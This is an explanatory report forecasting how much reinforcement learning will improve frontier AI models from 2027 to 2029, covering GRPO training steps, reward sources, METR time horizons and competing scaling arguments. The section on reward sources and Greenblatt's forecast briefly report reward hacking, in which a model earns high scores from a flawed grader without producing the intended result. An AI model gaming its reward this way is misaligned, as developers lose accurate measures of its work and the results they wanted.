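# Forecasting how far reinforcement learning will improve frontier AI models, 2027 to 2029

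## How reinforcement learning is added to a pretrained model

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Developers build the leading models in two stages. In pretraining, the model practices predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training covers all the training after that and aims to make the model answer questions, follow instructions and complete tasks. The part of post-training that has grown most since late 2024 is reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a check or a judge scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Forecasts of AI progress to 2029 depend largely on how much further RL can improve the models.

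DeepSeek-V3 is a useful example of the size of the first stage, pretraining, because the Chinese company DeepSeek published most of the details. The model has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes) and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that this took about 3e24 arithmetic operations, or FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros), by counting six operations per active parameter per token. Pretraining took roughly 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s.

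Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues documents. Given an exam question, it may write the answer or another exam question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor or predictor, and the many later techniques as mostly "harnessing" the resulting intelligence. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant during the RL stage.

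*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes three main methods of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training uses people's judgments about which of two answers is better. RL with verifiable rewards trains the model on tasks whose results a program can check. Imitation is limited because the model can only learn what the examples contain. In one experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning on the theory that human examples would keep the model from finding better ways to reason.

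### One training step

The best-documented method for the RL stage is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic have published much less about their own methods.

A step starts with a batch of tasks. For each task the model produces a group of rollouts, a rollout being one complete attempt with all its reasoning. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. A check then gives each rollout a reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the algorithm turns the reward into a score relative to the group, the advantage:

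advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the task is a competition mathematics problem whose answer is 12, and that two of eight rollouts end in 12. The mean reward is 0.25. Each success lies 0.75 above the mean and each failure 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each success therefore scores 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it averages, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

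With pass-or-fail rewards, the advantages depend only on the share of rollouts that succeed, which *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) calls q. A success scores √((1 − q)/q) and a failure −√(q/(1 − q)). For a group of eight:

| Successes out of 8 | Score of each success | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
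| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard task and strongly discourages a rare failure on an easy one. When all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the compute spent on them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) drops such groups from training for this reason.

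Tasks that are too hard often leave RL with no successful attempts to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail eight attempts in a row about 92% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that solves it once in four tries. RL therefore needs tasks near the edge of what the model can already do, and those tasks become too easy to be useful as the model improves. It also needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek attributes RL's success on V3 to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

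The last part of the step changes the parameters. Take a rollout with advantage A, and let ρ be the probability that the adjusted model gives it, divided by the probability at the time the model wrote it. GRPO adjusts the parameters to raise the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. If A is positive, raising ρ pays, but only up to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a successful rollout earns no further credit once it has become 1.2 times as likely. If A is negative, the same rule stops rewarding a decrease below 0.8. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. Then the next batch begins, with rollouts from the updated model.

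In its basic form, the method assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout. If a successful attempt contains a blunder that the model later repaired, the update makes the blunder more likely along with the rest of the attempt. This mostly averages out over many rollouts, since blunders are more common in failed attempts, but the training signal is still coarse. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, with 16 rollouts each, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. In pretraining, the same model had predicted 14.8 trillion tokens, each with a known right answer.

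### Where the score comes from

DeepSeek used only rules to reward R1-Zero during training. A program compared the model's final answer, which the model had to put in a box, with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. A second rule, weighted equally, rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between designated markers. Verifiable rewards like these are easy to compute and hard to dispute, but they exist only where somebody has an answer key or a test.

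Some tasks, such as writing a good essay or a tactful reply, have no answer key. In the older solution, which dates from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained against the reward model's scores. DeepSeek used a similar method to train the finished R1 for helpfulness, but had DeepSeek-V3 compare the 66,000 pairs of answers instead of people. By 2026, according to Lambert, RL environments in fields without automatic checks rely heavily on language models as graders.

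When another model scores the outputs, some scores will be wrong, and with enough training the model being trained will learn to exploit those errors. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage, because it had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without producing the result the designers wanted.

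### Why RL makes models reason at greater length

R1-Zero's average response length rose steadily during training, although the model received no reward for length itself. A model that writes out its steps and checks them gets more answers right, so long, careful attempts receive positive advantages more often than short guesses, and each update makes that style more common. Over the run, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, and accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

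The length of the responses seems to have helped accuracy. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on a rollout from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and it reports that accuracy and response length both jumped as a result. But the company also found that the finished R1 reasoned for longer than necessary on simple questions.

Training a model to reason at length changes how expensive it is to run as well as what it can do, because generating each token takes computation. RL produces models that can give better answers when they use more inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses to work on a task. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports AIME scores at several levels of inference compute. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74%. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts gave 83%, and picking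 from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function gave 93%. A benchmark score for such a model therefore depends on both training compute and inference compute, so a fair estimate of what extra RL achieved has to hold inference compute fixed. Long reasoning also increases the compute needed for training, because the model must generate long rollouts before it can learn from them.

### Yardsticks

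The simplest measure of progress is the pass rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Because answers vary between attempts, researchers usually sample several per question and average the scores; DeepSeek used 64 per question for AIME. This average, called pass@1, estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass rates are easy to understand, but they cannot exceed 100%, so a model that has gone from 16% to 78% cannot make the same gain again on the same test.

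Time horizon has no such ceiling in principle. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. In practice, the measure is limited by the length of the available test tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, the nonprofit that developed the measure, found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and said this was close to the most it could measure without new tasks.

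The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to get around the problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses the results of models tested on several of them to work out which benchmarks are harder. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI fits a capability number for each model and a difficulty number for each benchmark, and a model ranks higher if it does well on harder benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. In a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one of the index's developers said they had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

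Anthropic maintains its own version of ECI, called AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Few tests link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not comparable, even for the same model. AECI still matters to outsiders because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts it.

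Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training. It is the average, over a text the model has never seen, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. Some sources call the loss log-perplexity. A loss figure means little unless the reader knows which text it was measured on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured 13 of its base models on a fixed set of material from its own codebase. Those losses cannot be compared with a figure for web text. Kaplan points out that the RL stage has no effect on pretraining loss,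 so the measure can help to separate what pretraining contributed from what came afterward.

### From o1 to long agent tasks

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. The model solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time. Two charts in the announcement had more influence than the score. One plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the compute spent on RL, and the other plotted it against the compute spent on thinking at test time. Accuracy rose steadily in both, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Each time compute was multiplied by a given factor, accuracy seemed to rise by a similar amount, a pattern known as log-linear returns. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach differed substantially from those on pretraining. It did not state how much compute either chart covered, so outsiders could not tell how much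 a given level of accuracy required.

DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it trained by applying RL directly to the base model, in January 2025 and published the cost of the run that September. The run took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which comes to $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Khatri and colleagues put that at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. (The percentage matches a comparison of GPU-hours; a count of arithmetic operations might give a different one.) Because such a small share of compute had produced a large jump in mathematical ability, developers had a lot of room to increase it. They had already begun to do so. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute rose more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4.

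In estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reproduced by Lambert, pretraining falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections and the post-training category includes more than RL, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the shift away from pretraining is hard to doubt.

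The training tasks also changed. R1 had improved on DeepSeek-V3 far less in software engineering than in mathematics. DeepSeek explained that checking software tasks took so long that it slowed the whole RL process, so the company had done little RL on them. In mid-2025 Lambert wrote in *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that training rollouts for mathematics and code used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, that the next class of tasks would need 1 million to 100 million, and that he leaned toward pessimism about whether RL would work there. His 2026 slides include figures from a production run at Microsoft AI, a developer he places behind the frontier. Over one day and a million rollouts, the median mathematics or science attempt lasted 7 minutes, while the median software-engineering attempt lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns of acting and reading the result. Labs evidently do train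 on long tasks now, but 93 minutes is still well short of the multi-day projects at the far end of Lambert's range.

As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and write most of the code at the leading labs.

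A forecast for the next three years starts by multiplying the number of tenfold increases in developers' RL compute by the improvement from each increase. If RL compute grew thirtyfold by the end of 2029, for instance, that would be about one and a half tenfold increases, and under log-linear returns the gain would be one and a half times the gain from a single tenfold increase. The gain from each increase might not stay constant, and on a fixed set of tasks Khatri and colleagues fit curves that level off.

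Three further quantities determine whether the compute is useful. Labs need a supply of new tasks at the right difficulty, because the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all pass or all fail. R1-Zero's run needed roughly 208,000 questions, and those were short problems with known answers. Labs also need rewards that stay accurate when the work is long or its quality is a matter of judgment. The third quantity is transfer, which is how much training on one kind of task improves the model at others. If transfer is strong, a lab could train on work it can check and see gains across most other work, instead of having to build tasks and rewards for each kind separately.

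## The case that gains will continue at the recent pace or faster

People who expect RL to keep improving models at the recent rate argue mostly from a trend. The length of the tasks models can complete has grown exponentially for years, developers are still adding compute and improving algorithms, and no shortage has visibly slowed the growth. They argue that anyone who predicts a slowdown before 2030 has to explain what will cause it.

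### Greenblatt's log-linear forecast

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, quantified the argument in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025). OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3. Greenblatt thought the two base models were not very different, so he credited most of the improvement to RL. He guessed that o3's RL run took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining, and that AI companies already had enough chips for an RL run about thirty times as large.

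He forecast that performance on agentic software engineering, in which a model edits code, runs it and responds to the results, would improve roughly log-linearly for at least the next two or three orders of magnitude of RL compute. He called this a guess and made it conditional on the RL algorithms being well optimized. The thirtyfold increase would cover only part of that range, so the rest would have to come from growth in total compute. Greenblatt expected compute for the largest training runs to grow about 3.5-fold a year, because spending was growing 2.6-fold a year and each dollar bought 1.35 times as much computation as the year before. At that rate, going from thirty times o3's RL compute to a thousand times would take nearly three years.

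Better algorithms add to this. Epoch AI had estimated that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss falls by a factor of about three each year. To allow for better RL as well, Greenblatt raised the factor to 4.5 for work such as autonomous programming, though he said he had no good method for estimating it. Combined with 3.5-fold yearly growth in raw compute, this gives about 16-fold yearly growth in effective compute, which is the raw compute that would produce the same performance without the better algorithms. That is 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, of which raw compute supplies 0.54. If Greenblatt is right, more than half of the expected progress comes from algorithms, so slower growth in compute would reduce the gains but not end them.

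He also listed what could slow progress. In May 2025 the supply of useful environments was limiting RL, and reward hacking might make new ones slow to build. RL might mostly bring out abilities the base model already has, in which case the gains could stop early. He expected compute growth to slow by around 2029, as investment or chip-making capacity ran short, though he thought AI progress might take another two or three years to slow in response.

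Three months later, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that he had found some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. If they had been right, scaled-up RL might have produced models with an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. So the large increases in RL compute had brought somewhat faster progress but no great jump. This counts against the most optimistic forecasts of early 2025, but it fits log-linear returns well enough, since each tenfold increase in compute would then produce only one more gain of the usual size.

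### What researchers at AI companies expect

Dan Roberts of OpenAI has spoken of making RL the larger part of training, and SemiAnalysis estimates that the leading labs have since done so. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed three other researchers who could speak fairly openly about their work: John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten. The episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), uses the quotation "We're nowhere near the ceiling" as its subtitle.

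Patel first asked what technical problem would most likely explain a lack of superintelligence in 2036, if politics was not the reason. Millidge described models that become extremely good at anything developers put into a benchmark or an environment but remain worse at real work. He thought this unlikely, because RL already produces some generalization in practice. Schulman agreed that it was the scenario to consider. He said that models' weak spots, especially in judgment and in checking their own work, slow down the rest of the work, so a model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher a hundred times as productive. He also said that each new model amazes its users but starts to seem dumb after a month or so, and that this cycle might repeat more often than people expect. O'Neill wondered how far the current approach, a transformer (the standard design for language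 models) trained with RL, falls short of the best learner that a chip could run.

Only O'Neill's doubt is about the method itself. Millidge and Schulman asked how much of the improvement carries over to work outside training. That carryover could be smaller than hoped even if scores on the trained tasks keep rising on schedule.

### METR's time-horizon trend

The main evidence for a steady trend comes from METR. Its test suite, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes it, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. To find out how hard a task is, METR pays skilled people to attempt it and averages the times of those who succeed. Then each model attempts every task, normally six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

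P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 0.25^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a sixteenth of h if β is 0.5.

The first five rows below are METR's January 2026 estimates. The last row is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

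| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

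From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days. METR found a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, when counting only models from 2023 onward, and 89 days when counting only those from 2024 onward. At the 196-day rate, the horizon becomes 3.6 times as long after a year, compared with 17 times as long at the 89-day rate.

Forecasts based on the older rate have been too low. Cotra writes that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, when Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

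The length of any one model's time horizon is much less certain than the trend. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2.3 hours to 3.6, when METR changed its tasks and testing software. METR (2026) explained in a March note on its assumptions that failures on very easy tasks strongly affect the fitted curve and tend to make it too shallow. Reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would not affect the growth rate because it multiplies all horizons by the same number. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of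 the analysis. The blogger could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the growth rate.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 models without assuming that they are. He found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably explains some of the apparent speed-up since 2023. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon then rose from 1 hour to 5.3 hours in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. The uncertainty intervals on both estimates are wide, but this recent pace does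 not seem to be an artifact of the easier range.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its latest results on public models on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test suite has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is still doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year, so three more years at the same rate would make the tasks about a thousand times as long.

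The full title of the update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because the old tasks, none of which took a person more than 30 hours, have become too easy for the models. As a result, the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. Longer tasks help, but METR needs to know how long they take people. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and most of the human times in the new suite are also estimates. Errors in these estimates could affect the trend, because the newest models' horizons depend most on the longest tasks.

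Work that requires judgment is harder still to test, since people have to grade it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its own researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below. There are still too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast models are improving at them.

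### Inference compute beyond the training range

Gains could also speed up. One possible cause is AI's growing role in AI research. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Another possible cause is a change in what models can do with extra inference compute.

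Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that the first reasoning models, o1 and R1, improved with longer thinking only up to about the largest amount of compute per task they had used in training. For example, a model whose longest RL rollouts had 100,000 tokens of reasoning would gain nothing from a budget of a million. He believes that some newer models keep improving well past the amount they used in training, which he calls compute extrapolation, and that labs have begun to master this only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

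To keep one freakishly long rollout from setting the limit, Tillman measures from a level N chosen so that tasks using more than N account for at most 1% of all training compute. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The slope, p, compares the gains beyond N with those below it:

performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

Here C is the compute spent on the task, and f is the curve fitted to the results below N and extended upward. If a model gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute up to N, where it scores 60, the extended curve gives 80 at a hundred times N. If the model actually scores 70 there, its slope is 0.5, and if it still scores 60, its slope is zero.

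A higher slope makes each RL run more useful because training on long rollouts takes so much compute. A million rollouts of 100,000 tokens come to 100 billion tokens. A million rollouts of 10 million tokens come to 10 trillion, about two-thirds of the total used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. If gains extrapolate to longer rollouts, a lab that wants a model to make good use of 10 million tokens can train on the short ones and still get some of the benefit, instead of having to train on rollouts of about 10 million tokens. An improvement to the RL run then raises performance across a much wider range of token budgets.

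Outsiders cannot easily check how common this is, because labs do not publish how much compute they use per task in training. Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can check its own progress. Extrapolation also makes each task expensive for the user, so a striking result at a thousand times the usual budget may be a poor guide to everyday performance. It adds to METR's difficulties too, because its test runs have a token limit and a model that keeps improving with more tokens has no single time horizon.

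### How far the trend can be extended

There is good evidence that the trend has held for tasks that a program can score. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. Results on real work are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate the horizon on the companies' real tasks. At 80% success, his estimates are about 16 minutes and 9 minutes, while extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times higher.

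Part of that gap may come from requests that nobody could complete, an objection Naam says he has received. If one request in ten is impossible, a model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which sharply lowers the horizon. A constant gap, like ErnestScribbler's errors, would also leave the growth rate unchanged. However, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months is a short period, but if the difference lasts, METR's doubling time will not describe real research work.

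The inputs are still growing, though one source of growth is nearly used up. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, post-training and RL went from 5% to 55% of compute, a shift that by itself multiplied the compute available for them by eleven. A shift that large cannot happen again, because raising the share from 55% to 100% would less than double that compute. From here, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the labs' total compute, and any further acceleration has to come from algorithms, better tasks or compute extrapolation.

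Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's Anthropic assessment as finding no bottlenecks so far and no strong diminishing returns. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which predates the November update, likewise reports no sign that growth in the horizon is slowing. But an approaching limit would be hard to see in this data. Horizons might follow a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. At a tenth of its final height, the curve would be growing only 10% more slowly than a true exponential. The doubling time would have risen from 3.6 months to 4.0, and METR's error ranges are far too wide to show that change. Eleven months later, the curve would be at half its final height and growing at half the original rate. The trend is therefore good evidence about the next year or so. Whether it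 lasts to the end of 2029 depends on continued growth in compute, tasks and usable rewards.

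## The case that gains will slow as cheap scale-ups run out

Developers could multiply RL compute quickly in 2024 and 2025 because they had started with so little. In 2025, two researchers each concluded that such fast growth had to end soon and that progress might slow when it did. Josh You of Epoch AI compared the growth of RL compute with the growth of total training compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined how much performance had improved with each increase in RL compute.

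### How long RL compute could outgrow the total

When Josh You wrote in May 2025, OpenAI had recently released o3. OpenAI's launch chart showed that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which had been released only four months earlier. The chart almost certainly referred to RL compute. Total compute for the largest training runs was growing much more slowly, at about fourfold a year. RL compute is part of that total, so once it makes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

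Suppose a lab's RL run uses 1e24 FLOP while the largest complete training runs use 1e26. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a year. The two are equal after t years when

1e24 × 1000^t = 1e26 × 4^t

This simplifies to 250^t = 100, so t = log 100 / log 250 = 0.83 years, or ten months.

| Months from start | RL run | Largest complete run | RL as a share of the total |
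|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1e24 | 1e26 | 1% |
| 4 | 1e25 | 1.6e26 | 6% |
| 8 | 1e26 | 2.5e26 | 40% |
| 10 | 3.2e26 | 3.2e26 | 100% |
| 12 | 1e27 | 4e26 | 250% |

The last row is impossible, and a share of 100% would leave nothing for pretraining, so growth in RL compute has to slow somewhat before the tenth month. From then on, a tenfold increase takes 20 months instead of four. If returns are log-linear, the yearly gain from RL compute alone would be a fifth as large as before.

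The evidence about where RL compute started was thin. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 1e20 FLOP for RL, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 1e23, less than 1%. Both models had first learned to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, so they are a poor guide to what a frontier lab needs. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 6e23 FLOP or about 20% of pretraining, was probably too high. DeepSeek later reported 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, which comes to about 1.1e23 FLOP, or 4% of pretraining, at 30% of the chips' peak speed (the rate assumed for Nvidia's run). But RL compute was growing so fast that an error of that size moves the crossing point by less than four months.

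The shift went roughly as predicted. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, but that companies were working to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. By July, a launch chart for xAI's Grok 4 suggested that the model's RL compute about equaled its pretraining compute. SemiAnalysis's estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI show the same shift.

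However, progress has not visibly slowed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models and heavier RL arrived, although o1 came five months later. If fast growth in RL compute had been the main cause of that acceleration, ECI growth should have slowed again in 2026. Instead, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in the autumn, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). METR's time horizons also kept growing at their recent pace.

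Josh You had allowed for this outcome. He wrote that innovations in data or algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed. He also listed reasons RL could stall sooner, such as a shortage of suitable problems. Another was the compute needed for research, since a lab may have to run many parallel experiments to find out which problems and rewards work, and the compute figure for the final run excludes these experiments. His firm conclusion was about the growth of compute, and it has held up.

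### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, first published in October 2025, examines how much performance improves with each increase in RL compute. It starts from the two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement, which plot AIME accuracy against RL compute and against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but a later version of the charts with relative numbers confirmed that each covers a hundredfold range of compute.

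On a logarithmic axis, a straight line means

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. On the inference chart, accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% over the hundredfold range, so b is about 30. On the RL chart it rises from about 33% to 66%, so b is about 16, or close to half as much. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes two tenfold increases in inference compute but about four in RL compute. That is the origin of Ord's rule that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

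To match the gain from multiplying inference compute by some factor, RL compute must be multiplied by the square of that factor. Ten times as much RL compute therefore improves performance about as much as using √10, or 3.2, times as many tokens per answer.

Ord looked for the same slopes in other data. For inference, he found that scores also rose from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in compute for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a visual puzzle test. For RL, he used a chart from the o3 launch that covers four tenfold increases in training compute, three from o1 and one from o3. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

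He also compared finished models. On OpenAI's charts, o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for a model with ten times the RL compute. GPT-5 matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench (software repairs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). This would fit another tenfold increase, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than the curves.

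### What the slopes imply about cost

A lab pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model. Ord roughly estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than their base models but needed around 30 times as many tokens for their best results. The developers were already spending more on running models than on training them, so a thirtyfold increase in the cost of each answer is a serious expense. Gaining customers does not spread out this expense, because each one adds the same extra cost.

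More RL can reduce the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given score, and scaling it up added little to the total training cost while the RL stage was small. If RL costs r times as much as pretraining, then raising RL spending tenfold multiplies the total training cost by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

| RL compute before, relative to pretraining | RL compute after | Total training cost multiplied by |
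|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 10 times | 5.5 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 9.2 |

The benefit is the same in every row, about as much as tripling the tokens per answer. To get it, a lab has to increase its total training compute by 9% in the first row and by a factor of 5.5 in the third. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by nearly a million.

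To show how little such an increase would improve models, he compared it with the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies had estimated that matching 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Squaring the 1,000 gives a millionfold increase in RL compute for one GPT-sized jump. Starting from Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, this would take a million data centers of the same size and five years of the world's electricity. He expected scaling RL by 10 or 100 times to bring one or two more advances in reasoning, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

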